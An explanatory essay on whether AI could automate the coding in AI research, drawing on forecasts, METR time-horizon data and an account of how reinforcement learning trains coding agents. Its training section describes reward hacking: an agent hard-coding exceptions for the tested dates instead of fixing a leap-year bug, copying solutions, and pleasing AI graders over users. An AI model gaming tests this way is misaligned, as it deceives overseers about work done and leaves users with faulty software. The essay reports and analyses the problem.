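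Better code can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected gains from better design, faster analysis and fewer subtle bugs. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Its best model reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how wasteful the starting code was, and that real training runs would not speed up as much. Experiments can also only be shrunk so far, because some new methods work only at large scale. The savings are probably real, but nobody has shown that they are large enough, even with the extra agents, to get from 2.1 to 5.

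Long training runs are another source of delay. Suppose a new model takes nine months of preparation, 40% of which is coding, followed by a three-month training run. Instant coding would cut the preparation to 5.4 months and the total from 12 months to 8.4, so the company would go 1.43 times as fast. During the run, the company could improve models it has already trained, and it could avoid some of the wait by starting to prepare the next model.

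Someone also has to check the code. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck now that its staff produce so much more code. It also has an AI reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. A company could move faster by skipping human review, but it would then be running software that none of its staff understood. How much review slows research therefore depends partly on how much risk the company will accept.

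Finally, people still choose what to work on. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, and the company says its AI is still much worse than people at choosing goals. But Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate even if this never changed, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and each person can direct much more of that work once AI carries it out.

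That reply depends on how small the human share is. Anthropic describes setting directions as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, without saying how it measured this. Ignoring compute, Amdahl's law would limit progress to 20 times its current speed if the human share were 5%, and to 2.5 times if it were 40%. Progress could not exceed that limit unless AI also helped people choose directions better or faster.

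Anthropic's experience so far fits the modest view. In April 2026, when AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, the company judged that AI assistance was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that researchers could still have become more than twice as productive, since compute also limits the overall pace.

### Whether people keep finding new work

Narayanan thinks the work left to people will grow as coding takes less effort. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. AI reduces the work of writing and, he argues, increases the work in the other two parts. Several waves of tools each made programmers nearly ten times as productive, yet he estimates that employment in software engineering grew roughly 10,000-fold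 over the same period. He expects AI researchers to shift similarly from building systems to evaluating them.

More jobs don't necessarily mean slow progress, however. Software output rose enormously while all those programmers were being hired.

In a more direct argument about AI research, Narayanan says that if a company announced its AI had built its own successor, this might mean only that the AI had tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked. Automated tools have done that for years. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be very different. He expects AI to remain much better at tasks with checkable results, and creativity is hard even to test. But he accepts that AI could soon make AI systems much faster and more efficient, since speed and efficiency are easy to check. This is a large concession, because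 more efficient AI means more automated researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for claiming that AI will take decades to transform the wider economy, a claim Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes from their original essay. Factories, for instance, needed 40 years to reorganize around electric power. That precedent is a good reason to expect slow change at hospitals and law firms, but a weaker reason to expect it at AI companies, which can adapt their models to their own work. At Anthropic, the share of merged code written by AI rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about 15 months.

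The participants at CSET's July 2025 workshop disagreed about the same things. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures of how automation might proceed:

- AI automates a growing share of research, and a productivity boost of 20% grows to 10 times, 100 times and then 1,000 times as each bottleneck gives way.
- AI automates more and more, but new ideas become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
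- Amdahl's law holds. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but progress waits for jobs it can't do, such as coming up with whole research programmes.
- The work expands. Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution.

Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter soon, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slower progress could see a deep limitation, while people who expected rapid progress could see a problem with the tools that would soon disappear. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect rapid progress see acceleration, while the others suspect that these were just the easy tasks.

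### Whether the larger effect will come from the wider economy

Erdil and Barnett go further and argue that even full automation of research would matter less than using AI in the rest of the economy. They agree that an AI used only to automate all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth. But they calculate that research spending accounted for only about a fifth of US labour productivity growth since 1988 (about 0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year), while about half came from investment in equipment and other capital. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Companies capture only part of the benefits of their research, so Erdil and Barnett expect them to find ordinary work a more profitable use of AI.

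These figures are averages over all research, from a period when no invention could do the work of a researcher. They are good evidence about where AI will produce economic value, but little evidence about how fast AI itself will improve. On that question, Erdil and Barnett rely on the shortage of experiment compute and the marginal gains that earlier programming tools brought to research. Both accounts could be partly true if AI research accelerated first and most of the economic value came later from ordinary jobs.

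They expect AI to cause several highly visible waves of job losses across many industries before it greatly accelerates science or medicine, and they expect AI progress to come mainly from more computing power. Widespread automation of ordinary office work would support their account if AI were improving about as fast as its supply of chips allowed. It would be strong evidence against their account if AI began to improve much faster than the growth in computing power could explain, while most other jobs had hardly changed.

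Sales figures are a poor test of whether the bottlenecks are easing, because an AI that a company uses for its own research brings in no revenue. The automation of software engineering is also weak evidence, since coding is ordinary paid work as well as a part of AI research. Newman suggests looking at how widely the gains spread within AI research. The bottlenecks are probably easing if AI helps at least a little with a growing share of research tasks, and probably persisting if the gains stay large for coding and small for everything else.

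## The case that it is not a separate milestone from general intelligence

Both views so far assume that AI could take over all the coding in AI research while remaining worse than people at much other work. There are three reasons to doubt this. The last part of the job may require general intelligence, automation may be too gradual to have a moment of completion, and AI's abilities may be too uneven for any single milestone to describe.

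### Whether the last part of coding needs general abilities

Besides turning clear instructions into code, engineers at an AI company work out what vague requests mean, decide what to do first, divide the work among themselves and make sense of programs that other people wrote. An AI that did all of this reliably would have many of the abilities that a manager or an analyst needs.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how long AI would take to acquire these abilities. Its forecasters contributed to the April 2025 timelines forecast behind AI 2027. Dan Schwarz explained where they disagreed with the other contributors in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. Their middle estimate for when the superhuman coder would arrive was 2033, while Lifland's was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

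All of them used the same method. They started from an AI that matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of small AI engineering tasks. A person gets up to eight hours for each task, which typically involves changing about 250 lines of code, and a program scores the result. The forecasters listed what such an AI would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap. Lifland and Jurkovic give these middle estimates:

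| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handle large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Manage several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialize in an AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Meet the cost and speed requirements | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
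| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, though a sum of middle estimates is only a rough guide to the total. FutureSearch was the most optimistic about longer tasks. Nearly all of its disagreement with Lifland is over large codebases, missing feedback and "everything else", which together account for 44 of FutureSearch's months and 14.5 of Lifland's.

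Feedback was the biggest point of disagreement. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time. AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three for human experts. A substantial part of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings, which depends heavily on having a score to check. Real projects rarely provide one. FutureSearch's forecasters expected that an AI engineer would have to work out what dozens of colleagues want, even though their goals are hard to discern and keep changing. Schwarz adds that if a task takes people six months, producing examples of good work or checking an AI's attempts might also take six months.

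Lifland's estimate was lower because long projects already include many vague parts, so an AI that can finish them will have learned to cope with vagueness. But he admitted that progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly affected real work less than he expected. Jurkovic looked at METR's results for tidy and "messier" tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, AI in February 2025 did about as well on the messier ones as it had on the tidy ones 15 months before. On longer tasks the lag was seven months, but AI rarely succeeded at the messier ones at all. These lags are useful evidence about small tasks, but months of work with dozens of colleagues is very different, and the forecasters' ranges are wide to allow for that. FutureSearch's 80% range for the feedback gap ran from about two months to almost five years.

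The codebase milestone requires an AI to change more than 20,000 lines of code in files totaling more than 500,000 lines. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI would improve at this in much the same way as it improves at longer tasks. FutureSearch thought that such large changes differ in kind from small ones, so the trend might not continue. As for "everything else", Schwarz mainly suspected that AI agents would have trouble working together. Even to speed up one small program, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part, and how to combine the results.

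These arguments are better evidence that the milestone will come late than that it will coincide with general intelligence. Schwarz agrees that superhuman coding and general intelligence are different things. His colleagues thought that limiting the task to coding for AI research made the necessary planning ability easier to achieve, since an AI could learn how one company works without learning medicine or law. The extra months for cost and speed also matter less now, because the automated coder doesn't have to meet the thirtyfold requirements.

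Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, had a different reason to think that coding for AI research is unusually hard. He explained it in an October 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a simple chatbot, and coding agents had been little help. When he wrote his own routine to keep eight chips in step during training, the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They were good at routine code, and at helping him rewrite a program he understood in a language he didn't know well. But he said they were poor at "code that has never been written before", which is what people who build new AI models are trying to write. This was one reason he expected slower progress than many others did.

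Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding agents. In a February 2026 post quoted by Simon Willison (2026), he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He then had an agent improve the code that trains a small language model, and left it alone for two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the huge training runs that give a model most of its knowledge.

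Karpathy's experience is evidence that AI can become useful for unusual code well before it has general intelligence. It is weak evidence on FutureSearch's main worry, because his agent worked on a small program with a clear measure of success. The program was 630 lines long (Fortune, 2026), far shorter than the code that trains the leading models. Karpathy admitted that the work would be much more complex at the scale of those models, but called it "just engineering" and expected people to become optional. He still thinks people have to understand what they are doing, even if they outsource their thinking (Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*).

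### Whether there is a moment of crossing

Karpathy also told Patel that he found it hard to say where AI begins. Compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions, took over some of the programmer's work decades ago, and code editors and search engines also made programmers faster. He pictured an "autonomy slider" that moves gradually as people hand over more low-level work. In his view, the world has been in an intelligence explosion for a long time, and AI will help the economy keep growing at about 2% a year rather than speed it up. Patel replied that an AI able to replace a person would differ from earlier tools because it would be labour itself.

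A research scientist at a leading AI company took a similar view in an interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The scientist said people talk as if somebody will one day try self-improvement and get it to work, but the change seemed "much more gradual".

If the change is gradual, a milestone needs a clear dividing line, and readers of the AI Futures Project's forecasts have questioned its test for the automated coder. The test is whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI. One reader pointed out that either choice might ruin the company, so imagining the results wouldn't settle an argument about whether it had reached the milestone. Losing the engineers could be a catastrophe at first, then a serious but manageable setback, and finally no loss because the company had already let them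 go. If this took years, the definition wouldn't identify the year in which the company reached the milestone.

Even the two lead forecasters disagree about how capable an AI must be to reach this milestone. Kokotajlo's middle estimate is that, by METR's measure, the AI must have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person one year. Lifland's middle estimate is 125 years. Lifland thinks they differ partly because Kokotajlo requires less reliability, and partly because they count time differently when many people work on a project in parallel. Lifland's estimate is also high partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

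Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, since labour laws make layoffs a poor measure. Suppose a company has 300 engineers who each cost $500,000 a year, or $150 million altogether. It would reach the milestone when its spending on AI coding equalled some agreed share of that sum. An accountant could check this, but it might not show whether the company still needed its engineers. The company could spend $150 million on AI and still rely on engineers for everything difficult. If the price of AI then fell by 90%, the company's spending could drop to $15 million without its engineers becoming any more necessary.

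A third option is to measure how much AI speeds up research. One participant in Field and colleagues' study proposed looking for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make progress in algorithms 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times, but their ranges ran from about 2 to 40. This kind of definition comes closest to what makes the milestone important, but nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without AI, and any numerical threshold is partly arbitrary.

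A milestone can be worth naming even if it has no sharp boundary, especially if most of the effect comes near the end. By Amdahl's law, a coding project goes twice as fast if AI instantly does half of it, ten times as fast at 90%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. Patel made a related point that when a person does only the last 1% of any job, that person is the bottleneck, so wages might rise until AI can do that part too and then fall sharply. The speedup for AI research as a whole would be much smaller, because experiments and decisions would still take time.

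Progress in coding hasn't been entirely gradual. Karpathy wrote that programming had changed in December 2025 specifically, and The Decoder reports his conclusion that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". The agents had become more useful, though they were still far from replacing all engineers. This shows that steady improvement in AI models can suddenly change how people work.

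### Whether uneven abilities make the milestone less useful

An AI may be far better than any engineer at one task and fail at another that most engineers find easy. Lifland and Jurkovic called the AI systems of 2025 much less well-rounded than people. They guessed that an AI that completes 40% of tasks within a person's time and budget would complete only 45% to 50% if it could take ten times as long. So they considered requiring a success rate of more than 90% before calling an AI a superhuman coder, but settled on 80% because they expected later systems to be better at planning and correcting their own mistakes. They therefore assumed in their forecast that this unevenness would shrink.

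If AI's coding skills don't all improve together, a milestone that covers all coding will depend on whichever skill AI learns last. By then AI might have been superhuman at most of the work for years, and much of its effect on research would already have happened. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that "model spikiness" could also hold back self-improvement. An AI that is excellent at mathematics but weak elsewhere might get stuck on the parts of research it does badly, and improve itself quickly only once its abilities evened out.

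The unevenness of AI's abilities is an argument against treating coding as the moment when everything changes, but it also supports separating coding from general intelligence. General intelligence would probably take longer because it depends on the slowest skill to develop across nearly every profession. In October 2025, Patel noted that although AI models were supposed to be general, coding dominated the revenue AI companies earned from selling software developers access to them. Coding has plentiful training data, and Karpathy pointed out that programmers also already have tools that show exactly what an AI has changed, which don't exist for slides. Patel wasn't sure this fully explained coding's dominance, since AI had also disappointed him at simple writing tasks.

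Forecasters disagree about how long the gap between automated coding and general intelligence would last. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's model puts superintelligence about a year after an automated coder, with general intelligence somewhere in between. If AI's research taste improves at the slower rate Lifland expects, the interval from automated coder to superintelligence is 1.75 years. Karpathy's estimates suggest a longer gap. In October 2025 he thought agents that could work like an employee were about a decade away, and two months later he considered coding agents good enough to transform programming. However, useful coding agents are far from a full replacement for engineers, and he may have shortened his estimate since.

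A short gap between the two milestones wouldn't prove that they are the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a short gap because they think automated coding would speed up research that would otherwise take people years.

### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to take part in their study and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

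Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI would first help with coding, then take over larger parts of research, and eventually run the whole research process. They disagreed about how far apart these stages would be. One scientist at a leading company thought that an AI that was very good at coding would already be almost as good at machine learning research. But 15 participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

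Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would show that AI was close to automating research. Coding came up most often, in eight interviews. A professor suggested 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training AI models. Others mentioned the length of the tasks AI can complete, or a demonstration that it could train a fairly small language model almost by itself. Some of the proposed milestones had little to do with coding:

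- A doctoral student wanted AI to invent a new way to improve finished models and show that it works on a large one. The student also expected AI to make pretraining significantly more efficient within a year or two. Karpathy's 11% is a modest step in that direction.
- A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see AI get better at judging research ideas, including in fields it hadn't trained on.
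- The scientist who expected gradual change would look for the point when people could no longer understand how the models worked.

The clearest split was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles that would require new ideas. The company researchers had seen the latest systems firsthand, but they also had commercial reasons to be optimistic. Some participants said academics could damage their reputations by taking an intelligence explosion seriously.

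The study is better evidence about how researchers reason than about how many hold each view. The sample was small, and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author developed the categories for the analysis alone, and an AI model sorted participants into some of them. The interviews also took place before the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy noticed in December.

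### What each view predicts

If automated coding is a separate stage, there should be a period when a leading AI company no longer needs human coders but AI still can't do most other remote jobs. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, AI software should also improve several times as fast during that period. Demand for engineers at AI companies would fall while demand for people who choose research directions stayed high.

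If the last coding tasks require general intelligence, there would be little or no time between superhuman coding and general intelligence. AI companies would keep hiring engineers to interpret vague requests and coordinate projects, even after AI wrote nearly all the code. By the time they no longer needed those engineers, AI could also replace most of their managers and analysts.

If progress is gradual, as Karpathy expects, no single year would stand out in the record of AI progress, and people would still be arguing about when AI passed the milestone long after it had. If AI's abilities instead remained uneven, AI would make some parts of research hundreds of times faster while people kept doing other parts themselves for years.

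## How coding agents are trained for long tasks, and what they learn

Which of these predictions comes true depends partly on what AI learns when companies train it to write software. A language model first learns to predict text, including a lot of code. This teaches it to write a plausible function, but gives it little practice at finding a bug in someone else's program, trying a fix and noticing that the fix didn't work. Companies provide this practice through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely.

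### How one bug fix changes the model

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a growing industry that supplies the material for this training, mostly out of public view. Its main product is the environment, which contains everything the model can act on. For software, that usually means a snapshot of a codebase, with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. A task adds an instruction, such as to fix a certain bug, and a grader, typically a set of tests. Some tests fail before the fix and should pass after it. Others already pass and should keep passing, so that a fix that breaks something else is not accepted.

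Suppose the codebase is a calendar program that shows the wrong weekday for some dates after 29 February.

1. The training system starts 16 copies of the model, each with a fresh copy of the codebase. The model picks its words with some randomness, so the copies soon do different things.
2. Each copy works by itself, reading files, changing code, running it and reacting to the error messages, until it declares the job finished or runs out of time.
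3. The grader runs the tests. Four attempts pass and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0.
4. The system compares each reward with the group's average, which is 0.25.
5. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Every step of an above-average attempt becomes slightly more likely in the same situation, and every step of a below-average attempt slightly less likely.

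One common method, called GRPO, gives each attempt a score known as its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

The standard deviation here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a failed one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The 16 attempts might look like this:

| Attempts | What the agent did | Tests | Advantage of each |
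|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Found the faulty leap-year rule and corrected it | Pass | +1.73 |
| 1 | Spent 40 steps rewriting an unrelated file, undid that, then corrected the rule | Pass | +1.73 |
| 1 | Left the rule alone and added exceptions for the dates in the bug report, which are the only dates the tests cover | Pass | +1.73 |
| 5 | Corrected the rule but broke the code that prints the months | Fail | −0.58 |
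| 7 | Never found the rule | Fail | −0.58 |

The update depends only on the test results. It reinforces the 40 wasted steps in the second row as strongly as the correct repair that followed, and it discourages the work of the five agents that found the right rule but then made a mistake. Over thousands of tasks, much of this noise averages out, because pointless detours appear in failed attempts too. The fake repair in the third row doesn't average out, because it helps attempts pass, so training makes it more common.

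People in the field call this reward hacking. An agent might look up the solution online, or find the real fix in a later version of the codebase that somebody forgot to remove. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to secure a grader against it. Models had become better at not cheating over the previous year, but reward hacking was still a top concern.

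If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Companies therefore look for tasks that the model passes sometimes but not always. Several of the people interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Large groups make such hard tasks usable, because a model that passes a task 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but a 73% chance in 64 and a 92% chance in 128. As the model improves, it begins to succeed occasionally at tasks that used to be impossible. Once it passes a task about 70% of the time, the company might drop that task in favour of harder ones.

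The model can also be trained to imitate a good attempt. This requires only one success, so it suits tasks where a reliable grader is hard to build but someone can pick out good work.

### Why long jobs are harder to learn

A small bug fix might take an agent 50 steps, and a task that takes an engineer a week might take it thousands, but in both cases the grader returns a single score at the end. If step 1,400 of 2,000 ruined an attempt, the training update discourages the other 1,999 steps just as much. Comparing enough attempts will show which step caused the failure, but the number of attempts needed grows with the length of the task.

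Mistakes also accumulate. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. It would complete a 223-step job 80% of the time, a 693-step job half the time, and a 2,000-step job 14% of the time (0.999 to the power of 2,000). The agent can complete longer jobs by making fewer mistakes or by noticing and repairing them, and repair matters a great deal.

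Training on long tasks is also expensive. If one attempt takes eight hours, a group of 64 attempts takes 512 hours of agent time and teaches the model about only one task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu's start-up, Mechanize, that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, more than the $200 to $2,000 that most tasks cost to create. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt says that companies generally can't afford to train AI on jobs as expensive as the largest ones people will later give it. They have to hope that habits learned on smaller jobs carry over to larger ones, and he thinks that getting them to carry over might not be hard.

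Partial credit helps with the late reward. A grader might give a score of 0.6 to an attempt that passes six of ten groups of tests. In the calendar example, the five agents that corrected the rule but broke the printing would then rank above the seven that never found the rule. But a model can learn to collect the easy points and stop.

Long jobs can also exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. File contents and error messages fill the window long before a week's work is over. The agent usually writes a summary when the window is nearly full, then continues from that summary in an otherwise empty window. An attempt tends to fail if its summary omits a crucial fact, so training on the whole job, including the summaries, makes such omissions rarer.

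Alternatively, a lead agent can give parts of the job to other copies of the model, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context window, does its part, and returns a short report, so the lead agent doesn't have to read the thousands of lines the sub-agent read. Delegating makes the cause of a failure harder to identify, since it could be a bad instruction or bad work on a good instruction.

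Greenblatt built software to coordinate agents in this way. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a long job and treated the job as finished. Better instructions and coordination fixed much of this, and he expects further gains if companies train models to work inside such systems, for example by teaching them to write good instructions for other AIs. He thinks this kind of support matters most for jobs that would fill at least a third of the context window.

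### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the standard measure of progress on long tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement starts with people. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do its tasks as fast as they can, and takes an average of their successful times (for some tasks it has to rely on estimates). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade all of them. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

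chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for recent models, from METR's own data file:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon (95% confidence interval) |
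|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6, so the curve predicts that the model completes 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Extrapolating the curve to a 99% success rate would give a horizon of about 19 seconds, which mainly shows that the curve shouldn't be extrapolated that far. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability.

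The gap between the two horizons is wider than accumulating mistakes can explain. If an agent risked a fatal mistake at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon (693 steps against 223). For these three models, it is five to ten times as long. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a second try will usually succeed after the first fails.

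METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not how long the AI works on it. When agents complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were also new to each task. An engineer who already knew the codebase would often need much less than two hours for a task that METR rates at two hours.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, or 6.9-fold growth a year, compared with 165 days, or 4.6-fold a year, on the older tasks. All three figures describe rapid exponential growth, but the choice of tasks affects the measured pace and any forecasts extrapolated from it.

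Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between two minutes and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes METR's assumption roughly holds, so the problem affects comparisons between recent and earlier progress more than the recent trend itself.

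METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. To estimate the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. When an AI completes most of the longest tasks available, that length is near or beyond the end of the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about five hours to 60. Longer tasks are also expensive to add, because METR has to pay people to spend days on each one.

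METR posted this warning on 8 May 2026, when it added the series' newest reading, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations.

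### Very large jobs that are cheap to check

METR's figures are probably far too low for some kinds of software. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026, publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't require new ideas. He put this at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, though he had previously expected about four times. He also thought the horizon would be much shorter at a 90% success rate.

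Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write a large set of tests and then keep improving its program against them. It still makes poor decisions, but the next round of tests exposes many of them. An agent that makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 steps can complete a job of 693 steps half the time. If it repairs 99 out of 100 mistakes that would otherwise be fatal, it can complete a job of 69,300 steps half the time. An agent that repaired every mistake could go on indefinitely. For this reason, Greenblatt expects each doubling of the horizon on such tasks to be easier than the last.

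Easy checking also helps in two ways. The company can score huge numbers of attempts during training, and the agent can check its own work once it is in use. Some tasks offer only the first advantage, because the company has a grader that the agent can't use. Greenblatt thinks AI does much worse on those tasks, and that this drop in performance is larger than the further drop on tasks that even the company finds hard to grade.

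He tried this on two software projects that he thought would each take people three to 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. One resulting program matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The code was low quality, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up after themselves. On a hard AI research task that was just as easy to check, the agents made only between a few days and a little over a week of progress, largely because they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one person's estimates on tasks he doesn't name, so the 20-fold figure is best read as a rough guess.

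A larger public example followed in July 2026, when AI ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside web browsers, to the programming language Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Porting is close to ideal for this method because the old program already behaves correctly in most cases. An agent can give both versions the same input and compare the results, without having to decide what the program should do. Greenblatt had also found AI especially good at making replacements for existing software. The line count measures only the port's size, and a port could pass every comparison and still be hard for people to maintain.

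Some AI research work is similar, such as building well-specified internal tools or writing a faster version of an experiment whose design is already settled. Much of it is different. For example, the company may have to do an expensive run to find out whether a change makes full-sized training faster without harming the model.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Tests can miss a lot even in small jobs. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, long a leading benchmark for coding agents, which consists of real problems from open-source projects. They recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of those projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that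 passed the benchmark's tests.

That figure already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. When they reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, they approved only 68%. The researchers therefore scored every model relative to 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rates. There was weaker evidence that the gap was growing.

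Some of the rejected changes had bad style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. These were small jobs, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

The researchers point out that the comparison is harsh on AI in one way, because each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again. They don't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and they think better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, whose main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. So the result is good evidence that test scores overstate usefulness, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for the models of late 2026. Ugly code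 that works may be good enough for an experiment that runs once, but it causes trouble in a training system that hundreds of people will keep modifying.

Models also widen the gap by gaming the grader. METR has both software and human reviewers look for cheating in its test runs before it publishes a time horizon. When another AI does the grading, as is often the case for work that has no tests, a model can learn to produce what the grader scores highly instead of what the user wants. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains of this in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. He finds that it can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. This is an informed user's impression, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect from training that rewards whatever the grader scores highly.

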